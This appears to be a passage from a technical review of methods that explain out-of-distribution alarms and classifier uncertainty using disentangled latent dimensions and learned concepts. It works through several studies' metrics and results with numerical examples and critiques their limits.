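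The figures appear to use natural logarithms, in which case a factor with two equally common values has an entropy of 0.69. On that assumption, the mutual information gap is about 0.74 for the assigned dimensions and 0.007 for the earlier method. This is a large improvement, but the new method used the pairs of groups throughout training, while the earlier one used groups only to choose its settings and match dimensions afterwards. In addition, Ramakrishna and colleagues designed the earlier method for sequences of driving images in which a factor changes.

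Dimension 6 carried essentially all the information about which of the two training towns an image showed, whereas dimension 3 carried only about half the information about rain. Yet the AUROC was lower for the city than for rain. The gap was wider in a competing method that learns from similarity scores for pairs of images. Its city dimension also had a mutual information of 0.69, but it detected the third town no better than chance. A dimension can distinguish two known towns by giving them different values, even if a third town falls within one of their clusters. The third town, city five, might share buildings or road markings with one of them. High mutual information therefore supports a dimension's name but doesn't show that its alarm will work on new values of the factor.

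### Smaller encoders, but no new roads

Rahiminasab planned to extend the method to real recordings from nuScenes. In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) instead made the encoder small enough for a Jetson Nano, a cheap single-board computer. They trained a smaller network to reproduce the original's latent distributions, using versions of the adaptation and isolation rules to keep the factors separate.

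Removing half of the neurons in each layer reduced the encoder from 12.4 to 4.4 megabytes and the time per image from 132 to 54 milliseconds. The AUROC fell from 0.97 to about 0.86 for rain and from 0.88 to about 0.80 for the city, which the paper calls the background. The chance of ranking a familiar image as stranger than one with unfamiliar rain therefore rose from 3% to about 14%. This is a substantial loss for a system that has to choose between a cautious controller and a human driver, although Rahiminasab and colleagues describe the performance as preserved.

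The experiments used the same simulated images, with the same two factors. In the four years since the short nuImages test, the methods had become faster and better at separating rain from the town, but researchers had not tested them again on real street images. The simulator made the experiments possible because it can show the same town at any level of rain. With real recordings, a team would have to find drives along similar roads in different weather, and the traffic, light and season would usually differ too.

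### Novelty to the autoencoder and errors in driving

The two systems respond differently to a cause that nobody anticipated. In the 2021 method, the general detector can raise an alarm when none of the named dimensions does, as happened on the new road. The 2022 method tests only for rain and the city. Smoke from a fire might leave both dimensions unchanged and go undetected, or it might change dimension 3 and set off the rain alarm. The isolation rule trains dimension 3 not to respond to the difference between two towns, but it can't do the same for smoke because the training data contain none.

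Even when the named factor is right, it explains only why the image was novel to the VAE, not why the steering network was uncertain. In the experiments by Ramakrishna and colleagues, the VAE and the steering network were separate networks trained on the same kinds of scene. The steering network did make errors when rain or brightness went outside the training range, so novelty was a useful warning in those scenes. But a steering network may still steer correctly when a new skyline triggers the VAE's alarm, and it may make errors because of a faint road marking that the VAE loses when it compresses the image into 30 dimensions.

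Neither study measured the steering network's uncertainty. To connect the explanation to that network, researchers could measure its uncertainty, for example with an ensemble, and check whether it rises and falls with the rain dimension while the town stays the same. CARLA would allow this test because it can replay one route at many levels of rain.

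## Explaining existing out-of-distribution detectors with learned concepts

The driving alarms came from a separate VAE. Choi and colleagues instead explain the decisions of a detector that already works with a classifier, such as one based on the energy score, without changing the detector. They treat it as a black box, using only the score it gives each image. But they need access to the classifier's internal layers, and the score must have a usable gradient because they train by gradient descent.

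### Rebuilding a layer from concept scores

The method replaces one layer of the classifier with a copy built only from concept scores, then checks whether the detector still behaves in the same way. The first part of the classifier, $\phi$, turns an image into a grid of patches, with a list of numbers for each patch. The second part, $h$, turns this grid into class probabilities. The check has four steps:

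1. Multiply each patch's list by a matrix $C$, whose columns are the concept vectors. This gives one score per concept for each patch.
2. Feed these scores to a small neural network $g$, which rebuilds the original grid as well as it can: $\hat\phi(x) = g(\phi(x)\,C)$.
3. Pass the rebuilt grid through $h$ and compute the detector's score in the usual way.
4. Compare the result with the detector's behaviour on the original grid.

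Choi and colleagues used 100 concept vectors on the last layer before pooling in the image classifier Inception-V3. That layer has 2,048 numbers per patch, so the concept scores describe each patch with far fewer numbers. If the scores leave out something the detector depends on, $g$ can't restore it, and the detector's behaviour changes.

### Detection completeness

The comparison extends the completeness score for classifiers from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019). This score is the share of a classifier's above-chance accuracy that remains when the classifier works from the rebuilt layer. It applies to a whole set of concepts because some concepts are informative only together. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of ten independent features are present, and each feature is present half the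 time. Knowing nine of the features is no better than guessing, so those nine have a completeness of 0, while all ten have a completeness of 1.

For a detector, Choi and colleagues replace accuracy with AUROC and define detection completeness as

$$\eta = \frac{\max_g \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{rebuilt}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5} .$$

If the detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on the original features and 0.88 on the rebuilt ones, detection completeness is (0.88 − 0.5) / (0.90 − 0.5) = 0.95. A value of 0 means that the detector performs at chance on the rebuilt features. The value can be slightly above 1 if the detector happens to do better on the rebuilt features.

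Completeness does not measure how well the detector works. A poor detector whose AUROC falls from 0.60 to 0.595 also has a completeness of 0.95.

AUROC also depends only on how the images rank, not on which ones the detector gets wrong. Suppose the detector ranks two ID images, A and B, and two OOD images, C and D, in the order A, C, B, D, from most to least familiar. Three of the four ID-OOD pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the rebuilt features give the order B, C, A, D, the AUROC is still 0.75 and completeness is 1, but now A, rather than B, ranks below an OOD image. An explanation of the decision about A could therefore be wrong despite perfect completeness.

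### Concept separability

Even a complete set of concepts can make a poor explanation. If the images the detector accepts and those it flags have similar concept scores, and only $g$ can decode the differences, a user will learn little from the scores. Choi and colleagues therefore also want the two groups to have clearly different scores. They group images by the detector's decision rather than by their true source, because they want to explain the decision.

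To get one score per concept for an image, they take the largest absolute score over all its patches. With $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ as the average scores of accepted and flagged images, concept separability is

$$J_{\text{sep}} = (\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}})^{\top} S_w^{-1} (\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}}),$$

where $S_w$ adds up the spread within each group. The measure comes from linear discriminant analysis, a classical technique for finding directions that separate two groups.

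With a single concept, such as fur, separability is the squared gap between the average scores of accepted and flagged images, divided by the total spread within the two groups. Suppose three accepted images score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and three flagged images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The averages are 0.6 apart, and the squared distances of the six scores from their own group's average add up to 0.04, so separability is 0.36 / 0.04 = 9. If the accepted images scored 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 instead, the gap would halve and separability would fall to 2.25.

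### The training objective

Choi and colleagues learn the concept vectors and the network $g$ together, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log h_y(\hat\phi(x))\big] + \lambda_{\text{expl}} R_{\text{expl}} - \lambda_{\text{norm}} J_{\text{norm}} - \lambda_{\text{mse}} J_{\text{mse}} + \lambda_{\text{sep}} J_{\text{sep}} ,$$

where each $\lambda$ is a weight that they choose. The terms do the following:

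- The expected logarithm rewards rebuilt features from which the classifier still gives the right label.
- $R_{\text{expl}}$ rewards concept vectors that lie close to their nearest training patches and far from one another. The aim is for the patches that represent a concept to look alike, and for different concepts not to repeat each other.
- $J_{\text{norm}}$ is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt features of ID images.
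- $J_{\text{mse}}$ is the squared difference between the detector's scores on the original and rebuilt features, averaged over ID images and then over OOD images. It deals with the problem of images A and B, because it compares the scores image by image.
- $J_{\text{sep}}$ is concept separability.

The first two terms alone are the objective of Yeh and colleagues, which ignores the detector. Choi and colleagues use it as their baseline.

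Both $J_{\text{mse}}$ and $J_{\text{sep}}$ need examples of OOD images during training. These auxiliary images should come from a different source than the final OOD test images, or the test would show only that the concepts work on data they were fitted to.

### Results for five detectors

The ID data were Animals with Attributes (AwA), about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, which the classifier labelled with 92% accuracy. For the auxiliary images, Choi and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, after removing any that showed animals in AwA. The test images came from Places and SUN, two collections of scenes, and from Textures, which shows surfaces and materials.

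Three of the five detectors used MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis distance, respectively. The other two were ODIN, which softens the class probabilities and slightly alters the image before taking the largest probability, and Generalized ODIN, a variant that needs no OOD images for tuning. The table gives detection completeness on Places.

| Detector | Baseline | With $J_{\text{norm}}$ and $J_{\text{mse}}$ | With $J_{\text{sep}}$ as well |
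|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.774 | 0.947 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.951 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.951 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.965 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.950 | 0.961 |

If a detector's original AUROC were 0.90, the increase for energy from 0.671 to 0.943 would mean that its AUROC on rebuilt features rose from 0.77 to 0.88. The gains were even larger on Textures, where the baseline scored between 0.56 and 0.62 and the full objective between 0.94 and 0.95.

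In the energy experiments, the baseline concepts explained the classifier fairly well, preserving 97.7% of its above-chance accuracy. But the energy score also depends on the overall size of the logits, which doesn't affect the predicted label. A rebuilt layer that turned logits of (10, 0) into (2, −8) would leave the label unchanged but distort the energy score.

The separability term, $J_{\text{sep}}$, raised completeness for four detectors but lowered it slightly for the energy detector, from 0.965 to 0.943 on Places and by a similar amount on SUN and Textures. A clearer contrast between accepted and flagged images may make the explanation less accurate, because $J_{\text{sep}}$ rewards a concept for differing between the two groups whether or not the detector's score depends on that difference. When Choi and colleagues increased the term's weight further, completeness fell, and so did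 the similarity between each concept and the patches meant to illustrate it.

The separability scores are harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues report the median gain over the baseline across the 50 classes, so the baseline should score 0, but they give it scores of 0.44 to 0.69 on Places. The full objective scored between 1.8 and 2.8, so the ranking is clear, but it would be unwise to read these numbers as percentage improvements.

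### Shapley importance of concepts

A set of 100 concepts is too large to show a user, so Choi and colleagues rank the concepts by Shapley value, a measure from game theory of each contributor's share of a joint result. A concept's importance is the average increase in completeness from adding it to the set, taken over all possible orders of adding the concepts.

Suppose fur has a completeness of 0.6 alone, an oval face has 0.3 alone, and the two together have 0.95. There are two possible orders:

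- If fur joins first, it adds 0.6 and the face then adds 0.35.
- If the face joins first, it adds 0.3 and fur then adds 0.65.

The importance of fur is the average of 0.6 and 0.65, which is 0.625. The importance of the face is the average of 0.35 and 0.3, which is 0.325. The two values add up to 0.95, the completeness of the pair.

A concept's importance depends on which other concepts are in the set. If two concepts were identical, and completeness were 0.6 with either one or with both, each would get an importance of only 0.3, and an important property might drop out of the top five. Choi and colleagues therefore remove any concept vector whose inner product with another is above 0.95.

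They calculate the values separately for each predicted class, using only the images that the classifier assigns to that class. Fur may therefore be important for telling accepted "collies" from flagged ones but unimportant for "dolphins". Each value describes the images in a class as a group, so it does not show how much fur contributed to the score of any one photograph.

### Dolphins, collies and the ID concept profile

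Choi and colleagues explain a decision about one image by comparing the image's concept scores with an ID concept profile. The profile is the average of the scores for ID images that the classifier put in the same class and the detector correctly accepted. The user sees a bar chart of the most important concepts for the class, with the image's scores next to the profile.

For images that the classifier labels "Dolphin", the most important concepts for the energy detector are "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". The scores of accepted images resemble the profile, while those of flagged images differ from it. Because "wavy surface of the sea" describes the background, the detector might flag a dolphin in a concrete pool. A user could test this by collecting such photographs.

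The examples for "Collie", where the important concepts are "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face", include two of the detector's mistakes. In one, the detector accepted a photograph from Places, which counts as a false acceptance because Places is the OOD dataset. The photograph's score for "furry dog skin" was as high as in the collie profile, and fur was visible in it. Choi and colleagues call such an error understandable. If the fur belonged to a collie, the photograph was arguably mislabelled as OOD and the detector was right to accept it.

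The detector's other mistake was flagging a photograph of a horse, which the classifier had labelled "Collie". AwA includes horses, so this counts as a false alarm, but in practice the flag would have stopped a wrong label. The photograph's concept scores matched neither the collie profile nor the horse profile, whose main concepts were a "round brown body" and a "brown oval face of horse". Choi and colleagues suggest adding more varied horses to the training set, such as ones with black and white hair. This is a much more specific remedy than they could have drawn from the alarm alone, but they did not retrain the classifier to test it.

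With the baseline concepts, accepted and flagged "collies" had similar bars, and the top concepts were only vaguely dog-like. The full objective directly rewards separability, so it should produce a clearer chart. That chart is evidence that the training succeeded, but not that the detector depends on fur.

In another example, for the class "Buffalo" and training without $J_{\text{sep}}$, the most important concepts for the label differed from those for the energy detector's decision, whereas the baseline gave largely the same concepts for both. If that difference is real, an explanation of why the classifier chose "Buffalo" could not be reused to explain why the detector raised an alarm.

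### The choice of auxiliary images

The method needs a set of OOD images before it can explain any alarm, and such images may be hard to find in some fields. Choi and colleagues tried replacing the COCO photographs with artificially altered copies of the AwA training images. For the energy detector, completeness stayed at 0.941 on SUN and fell slightly on Places, from 0.943 to 0.940, and on Textures, from 0.936 to 0.927. Classification completeness fell from 0.980 to 0.955. So a user may be able to do without real OOD images, though the experiment covered only one detector and did not compare the resulting explanations.

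A more serious limitation is that the tests cover only obvious shifts, from animal photographs to scenes and surfaces. A concept such as fur is well suited to telling these apart, but it may be little help in telling a dog from a wolf, or a clear photograph from a foggy one. High completeness on Places doesn't show that the same concepts could reproduce the detector's decisions in these harder cases, especially if the concept space doesn't capture what is new about the image.

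Other studies of concept-based explanations confirm that the choice of images matters. Ramaswamy (2023) found that changing the dataset used to probe a network can significantly change the explanation. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in classifiers that first convert a network's features into named concepts and then predict the class from those concepts. They used computer-drawn shapes, for which the true concepts were known.

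Concepts such as "striped", learned from abstract patterns, were 98% accurate on new patterns but only 77% on the shapes. The final classifier still labelled every shape correctly because it had learned to compensate for the faulty concepts, which hid the problem. Replacing it with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes reduced accuracy to 21%.

The concepts of Choi and colleagues are less exposed to this problem, because the training also uses the classifier's own ID images. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the auxiliary images from the target ones. The more easily it told them apart, the larger the concept errors were, with a correlation above 0.9. This check needs no concept labels, so a team could still use it to compare COCO with the images it expects its system to receive.

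### Names given by the reader

Training produces numbered vectors, and "furry dog skin" is a person's description of the patches that score highest on vector 54. Another person might describe the same patches as "fur", "brown and white" or "out-of-focus grass behind an animal", and the method cannot choose among these descriptions. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists ambiguous interpretation among the four main weaknesses of concepts learned without labels.

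The concepts' names become less certain as the weight on separability grows. Choi and colleagues show a patch as an example of a concept only if its score is above 0.8. With a weight of 75 on $J_{\text{sep}}$, the average score of the nearest patches was 0.768, which would leave many concepts with few examples to name them from.

People can name learned concepts reliably in simple cases. Yeh and colleagues trained a network on images of up to 15 coloured shapes, only five of which affected the correct answer. They showed people ten patches for each learned concept and asked which shape the patches had in common. All eight people who saw patches from their method identified all five relevant shapes, while those who saw patches from other methods identified 2.75 to 3.9 on average. But a cross or a triangle is much easier to name than a texture, and all the images came from the training distribution.

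A person names each concept from familiar images, but a user reading an explanation of an OOD alarm applies that name to an unfamiliar image. A vector that responds to dolphin skin in AwA might respond to wet rubber elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a related problem with a different kind of learned concept. It used a vision-language model to check whether each image's most active concepts matched its content, and they matched less often for OOD images than for ID ones. The gap was larger in the network's later layers, and Choi and colleagues take their concepts from a late layer.

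Choi and colleagues did not test their explanations on people. They describe a user study as the ultimate test, but one that is hard to design. People can guess which features should identify a collie and compare their guesses with an explanation, but to judge an OOD detector they would need a sense of the whole range of familiar images, which a few examples may not give them. This is a fair concern, but a more modest study seems feasible. Researchers could show people the bar charts and ask them to predict whether the detector will flag a new photograph, much as participants in the CLUE studies predicted a model's uncertainty.

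### Whether the detector uses the concepts

A completeness of 0.96 shows only that the concept scores carry enough information for $g$ to rebuild features that give similar results. Directions without any meaning can do that too, so high completeness does not show that the detector bases its decisions on fur, faces and water.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the representation (3, 4) scored 5 and 0 on the concept vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each vector by its score and adding the results gives back (3, 4). Any two vectors that point along different lines also allow exact reconstruction, so every such pair has a completeness of 1, whether or not either vector corresponds to fur.

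Real representations in a layer with 2,048 numbers per patch tend to vary in far fewer than 2,048 directions, so fewer vectors may be enough to capture them. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if all the representations lie in a flat subspace of $m$ dimensions, $m$ random vectors are enough to recover them exactly. In their experiments with CIFAR-100, classifiers built on random concepts were about as accurate as classifiers built on the same number of meaningful ones.

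Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested the completeness measure of Yeh and colleagues in a similar way. With random concepts, the rebuilt features led to the same top class as the original features for 97.6% of images. The figure was 9% with vectors from the classifier's own final layer, even though these describe its calculation perfectly. The measure is clearly unreliable, since it ranks random concepts far above a perfect explanation.

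Detection completeness is probably harder to satisfy by accident. The random concepts that gave the right top class also gave logits that were wrong by an average of 168, which would spoil an energy score, and $J_{\text{mse}}$ penalises such errors. The low baseline results for all five detectors show that matching the labels is not enough. But the baseline comparison doesn't rule out that 100 random vectors, with a $g$ trained on the same objective, would score about as well as the learned ones, and testing this would be simple and valuable.

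Meaningful concepts can also have high completeness without affecting the detector. Suppose a detector's score depends only on fur and separates ID from OOD images perfectly. Grass appears in 90% of the ID images and 10% of the OOD images. If grass is the only concept, $g$ can learn to put fur into the rebuilt features whenever the grass score is high. The detector then has an AUROC of 0.90 on the rebuilt features, counting ties as half, which gives grass a completeness of 0.8. But removing the grass from a photograph would not change the score the detector gives the photograph using its original features.

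Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* that completeness measures whether concepts are sufficient for a prediction. They contrast it with TCAV, an earlier method that uses the gradient of the prediction along a concept vector and, under certain assumptions, measures whether a concept is necessary. The grass in the example is nearly sufficient to predict the detector's decision but not necessary for it.

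The completeness of 0.96 for MSP does not apply to the bar chart that the user sees. The calculation behind it runs the scores for every patch through $g$ and the rest of the classifier, while the user compares one bar per concept, for only a handful of concepts, with a profile by eye. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a faithfulness test should combine concepts in a way a person could follow, such as a sum weighted by importance. When they did this with the concepts of Yeh and colleagues, the sum gave the classifier's top class for only 6.3% of images. They did not test the detector concepts, which might do better.

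One way to close this gap is to base the alarm on the comparison with the profile. Dreyer (2024), in *Understanding the Extra Ordinary*, measures how far an image's use of concepts departs from a typical pattern for its class, and uses that distance to detect OOD images. The concepts that differ most are therefore part of the reason for the alarm, even if their names are wrong. *STOOD-X* also builds its own detector, but it bases the alarm on distances between representations and adds the concepts in a second stage, so users still need to check that the concepts match the alarm. Neither method can explain why a team's existing energy detector flagged a photograph, because each replaces that detector with its own.

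## Separate concepts for certain and uncertain images

Roberts and colleagues need only a batch of unlabelled images and the classifier's own uncertainty about them, not the example OOD images that Choi and colleagues need to fit their concepts to a detector. They split the batch by whether the classifier is certain or uncertain about each image, then learn a separate set of concepts from each group. Most earlier methods explained uncertainty for one image at a time, but this one can also show what the uncertain images have in common.

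### Splitting the batch

Roberts and colleagues first use Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the classifier's total uncertainty about each image. This uncertainty can be high for ambiguous images as well as unfamiliar ones.

To avoid choosing a threshold by hand, they fit a Gaussian mixture to the uncertainty values of the whole batch. The mixture treats the values as coming from two overlapping bell curves, and the curve with the higher mean represents the uncertain images. For an image with uncertainty $u$, the probability that it belongs to the uncertain group is

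$$f(u) = \frac{p_{\text{unc}}(u)}{p_{\text{unc}}(u) + p_{\text{cer}}(u)},$$

where $p_{\text{unc}}$ and $p_{\text{cer}}$ are the heights of the two curves at $u$.

Suppose the curves are centred on 0.4 and 2.0 bits and both have a standard deviation of 0.4 bits. For an image with $u$ bits of uncertainty, the log-odds of belonging to the uncertain group are then $10u - 12$. The probability is 0.12 at 1.0 bits, 0.5 at 1.2 bits and 0.88 at 1.4 bits. The formula gives the curves equal weight, which Roberts and colleagues impose after fitting. Without equal weights, a batch with nine certain images for every uncertain one would move the dividing line from 1.2 to about 1.42 bits.

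The mixture always produces two groups, even if the uncertainty values form one continuous range. If the classifier labels an OOD image confidently, the mixture puts that image in the certain group, where its features help define the "certain" concepts. Like CLUE, the method can explain an OOD image only if the classifier is uncertain about it.

### Factorizing patches into concepts

The next step cuts the images into patches and passes them through a pretrained network, which turns each patch into a list of activations. Roberts and colleagues take the activations from a point where the network has replaced all negative values with zero. They stack the lists into a matrix $A$, with one row per patch, and apply non-negative matrix factorization (NMF):

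$$\min_{W \ge 0,\; V \ge 0} \lVert A - WV^{\top} \rVert_F^2 .$$

The expression sums the squared errors over all entries of $A$. Each column of $V$ is a concept vector, and each row of $W$ lists how much of each concept a patch contains.

In a tiny example with three activations per patch, let "fur" be the concept vector (2, 1, 0) and "blur" be (0, 1, 3).

| Patch | Activations | Amount of fur | Amount of blur |
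|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp fur | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Blurred background | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| Thick fur, slightly blurred | (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |

Twice the fur vector plus the blur vector gives (4, 3, 3), so the factorization reproduces the third patch exactly. If negative numbers were allowed, the vectors (2, 2, 3) and (2, 0, −3) would fit all three patches equally well. The sharp fur would be half of the first plus half of the second, and the blurred background would be half of the first minus half of the second. Such a subtraction is hard to describe in words, and NMF rules it out because it can only build a patch by adding concepts.

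This restriction reduces the problem of rotated axes in a VAE but doesn't remove it. Suppose every patch with fur is also blurred, and the batch contains only the patches (4, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 3), the second of which is one part fur and one part blur. NMF could then use these two mixtures as its concepts, since they contain no negative numbers and fit the data perfectly. It can separate fur from blur only if the two vary separately across the images.

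Roberts and colleagues took this method of finding concepts from earlier work on explaining predictions, including *CRAFT* (2023). For the class "chain saw", the method found six concepts, which seem to be the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Roberts and colleagues run one factorization on patches from the certain images and another on patches from the uncertain images.

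Each factorization is optimized only to reconstruct its own group's patches, not to find differences between the groups. If grass is common in both groups, both sets will probably include a grass concept. A concept's presence in the uncertain set is therefore not enough to explain the uncertainty.

### Measuring importance with Sobol indices

To find out which concepts matter, Roberts and colleagues change the amounts of the concepts in an image and record how the probability $f$ responds. They summarise the response with the total Sobol index, which for concept $i$ is

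$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{w_i}(f \mid w_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} .$$

Here $w_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ and $w_{\sim i}$ is the amounts of all the others. The numerator is the variance of $f$ when only concept $i$ varies, averaged over many settings of the other concepts. The denominator is the variance of $f$ when all the concepts vary.

Suppose a dog breed classifier is uncertain only when it detects both wolf-like fur and a Samoyed-like face, because the two suggest different answers. Suppose also that all four combinations of the concepts being present or absent are equally common.

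| Wolf-like fur | Samoyed-like face | $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0 |
| Present | Absent | 0 |
| Absent | Present | 0 |
| Present | Present | 1 |

The overall variance of $f$ is 3/16. When the face is present, adding or removing the fur switches $f$ between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/4. When the face is absent, the fur makes no difference, so the variance is 0. The average of these two variances is 1/8, so the total index for fur is (1/8) / (3/16) = 2/3. By symmetry, the index for the face is also 2/3.

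A simpler index, the first-order index, measures only how the average of $f$ changes with each concept. The average is 1/2 with the fur and 0 without it, so its variance is 1/16 and the index is 1/3. The first-order indices add up to only 2/3 because they leave out the effect of the combination. The total indices count that effect for both concepts and add up to 4/3, so they can't be read as shares of one whole. They still seem the better choice here, since Bley and colleagues found that squares and products of features dominate predictive uncertainty.

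The index can be misleading for highly uncertain images, which most need explaining. In the mixture with log-odds of $10u - 12$, removing a concept might lower an image's uncertainty from 2.5 to 2.0 bits, a substantial drop, but $f$ would fall only from 0.999998 to 0.9997. The index also divides by the total variance, so a concept can have a high index even when $f$ hardly varies. Roberts and colleagues suspect a related problem in their own results, because changing one concept in an already highly uncertain image may not affect its uncertainty much.

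### Local and global importance

Calculating the indices for one image gives the local importance of each concept. Roberts and colleagues add a heat map showing where the important concepts appear in the image. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) supports this combination of concepts and locations.

The classifier in the white wolf example was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, adapted to classify ten dog breeds. White wolves are one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k, the usual training set for a pretrained ResNet-50, so the network had probably learned to recognise wolves before its final layer learned to distinguish the breeds. An animal missing from both stages of training might not produce concepts as clear as a wolf's head or fur.

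Global importance is the average of the local importances over a group. Suppose blur has an importance of 0.9 in one uncertain image and 0.1 in another, while wolf-like fur has 0.1 in the first and 0.7 in the second. The global importances are 0.5 for blur and 0.4 for fur. A team could use these averages to decide whether to fix the camera or collect photographs of wolves first. But the same averages could come from a group in which both concepts were moderately important in every image. Rare causes also get a very low global importance. A concept with an importance of 1 in one uncertain image out of 50, and 0 in the others, has a global importance of only 0.02.

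### Rejecting images

Since the true causes of uncertainty are hard to establish, Roberts and colleagues tested whether their concepts were useful. In the first experiment, a system had to reject the images it was most likely to get wrong. Each of 20 runs used 1,000 images, 40% of them OOD. The familiar images came from ten ImageNet classes, taken from a set of dog breeds and a set of easily distinguished objects. The OOD images came from NINCO, a collection chosen to contain no ImageNet classes.

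The researchers plotted accuracy on the remaining images against the share rejected and compared the areas under the curves. None of the classifier's labels fits an OOD image, so accuracy could be at most 60% before any rejections. A perfect rule would first reject the 400 OOD images and any familiar images that the classifier got wrong.

The baselines rejected images in order of total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. The two new rules used 55 concepts from the certain group and 35 from the uncertain group, and started by finding the concept with the largest amount in each image:

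- The concept-only rule first rejects images whose top concept comes from the uncertain group, starting with the concepts of highest global importance.
- The weighted rule combines the source of the top concept with $f$, using a weight of +1 for concepts from the uncertain group and −1 for concepts from the certain group. It rejects the images with the highest results first.

Under the weighted rule, an image with $f = 0.6$ and an "uncertain" top concept goes before one with $f = 0.9$ and a "certain" top concept. The order of the remaining images is less clear. If the rule multiplies $f$ by the weight, as the word "weighting" suggests, images with "certain" top concepts end up in the wrong order, because one with $f = 0.1$ gets −0.1 and goes before one with $f = 0.9$, which gets −0.9. Adding the weight to $f$ would avoid this.

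The weighted rule had the largest area under the curve. A significance test comparing it with total uncertainty gave a p-value below one in a million. With 20 pairs of results, the p-value can be that small only if the weighted rule did better in every pair, but it does not show how large the advantage was.

The concept-only rule beat the baselines at medium rejection rates but did worse at high ones, probably because it gives the same rank to all images with the same top concept. With 90 concepts, it can sort 1,000 images into at most 90 levels, whereas an uncertainty value can rank almost every image separately.

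Both new rules also removed more OOD images than the baselines when they rejected more than about 20% of the batch. At lower rejection rates, the weighted rule did about as well as total uncertainty, so the concepts helped least with the images a system would reject first.

The method also had an advantage that may not carry over to ordinary use. It learned its concepts from the batch it was sorting, which included 400 OOD images. NMF minimises the total error over all patches, and with this many OOD images, it could lower that error by using some of its 35 "uncertain" concepts to describe them. If only one image in 1,000 were OOD, a concept for that image would hardly reduce the total error, and the factorization might describe it with concepts learned from ordinary images.

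*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) gives some independent support for using concepts to judge predictions. It detects a classifier's failures from the order in which an image activates several concepts for each class. The paper reports that this method lowers the false positive rate by 3.7% on ImageNet and 9% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. As with the rejection rules, the gain suggests that concepts hold information about reliability that the class scores leave out.

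### Separating corrupted images from new animals

In the second experiment, Roberts and colleagues asked whether concepts could distinguish uncertainty caused by new animals from uncertainty caused by image distortion. The two need different responses, since a team choosing images for retraining would want to keep clear photographs of new animals but discard photographs too distorted to be useful.

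The researchers trained a final layer to classify ten dog breeds on top of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50. They took 1,000 test photographs of dogs, distorted 10% of them with one kind of noise or blur, and added 150 OOD images from NINCO. They then tested whether their method could remove the distorted images from the uncertain group while keeping the informative ones.

This requires someone to decide which concepts represent noise. The plan is for a person to do this by looking at the patches for each "uncertain" concept, but in the experiment the researchers simulated the person with a logistic regression classifier. They trained it to recognise the noise in image patches from the amount of each concept in the patch. They then ranked the images by the total amount of the noise concepts each contained, or by the total local importance of those concepts.

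The baselines discarded the most uncertain images first. For each method, the researchers varied how much of the uncertain group they kept and recorded what percentage of the remaining images was informative. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, averaged over 20 runs.

| Distortion | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Concept importance | Concept amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
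| Gaussian blur | 79.6 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 89.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 77.2 | 76.7 | 85.4 | 88.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 82.3 | 70.8 | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| Motion blur | 77.5 | 80.4 | 87.0 | 89.2 |
| Radial blur | 82.2 | 73.1 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| Wave noise | 80.8 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| Average | 79.9 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 88.4 |

Aleatoric uncertainty also averaged 79.9. Ranking by concept amount did best for every distortion, though for wave noise it tied with concept importance and beat epistemic uncertainty by only half a point.

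The chance level for these areas depends on the share of uncertain images that were distorted, unlike an AUROC, where it is always 50. If a fifth were distorted, discarding images at random would score about 80, because on average 80% of the remaining images would be informative, and a perfect ranking would score about 98. On that assumption, total uncertainty did no better than chance, and concept amounts scored nearly halfway between chance and a perfect ranking.

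The comparison favours the concepts because the simulated person learned from examples of the noise and the uncertainty baselines did not. A fairer baseline would be the same logistic regression trained on the network's original activations. If it did equally well, the concepts would still be easier to inspect, but they would not be responsible for the better filtering. The experiment shows that the concepts contain enough information to find distorted images, but not that a person looking at the patches would pick out the right concepts, or that retraining on the selected images would improve the classifier.

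### Whether a concept causes the uncertainty

A concept can accompany uncertainty without causing it, as with the grass in the detector example. If most of the uncertain photographs show wolves in snow, NMF will probably find a snow concept, even if snow doesn't affect the classifier's output.

The Sobol index can reveal whether the classifier uses snow, because it measures how $f$ changes when the amount of snow changes. If the classifier ignores snow, snow's index is zero. This makes a concept's importance better evidence of a cause than its amount, at least within the model. But snow and white fur must be separate concepts. If the factorization combines them, the combined concept will have a high index because of the fur, and a person who names it "snow" will wrongly blame the snow.

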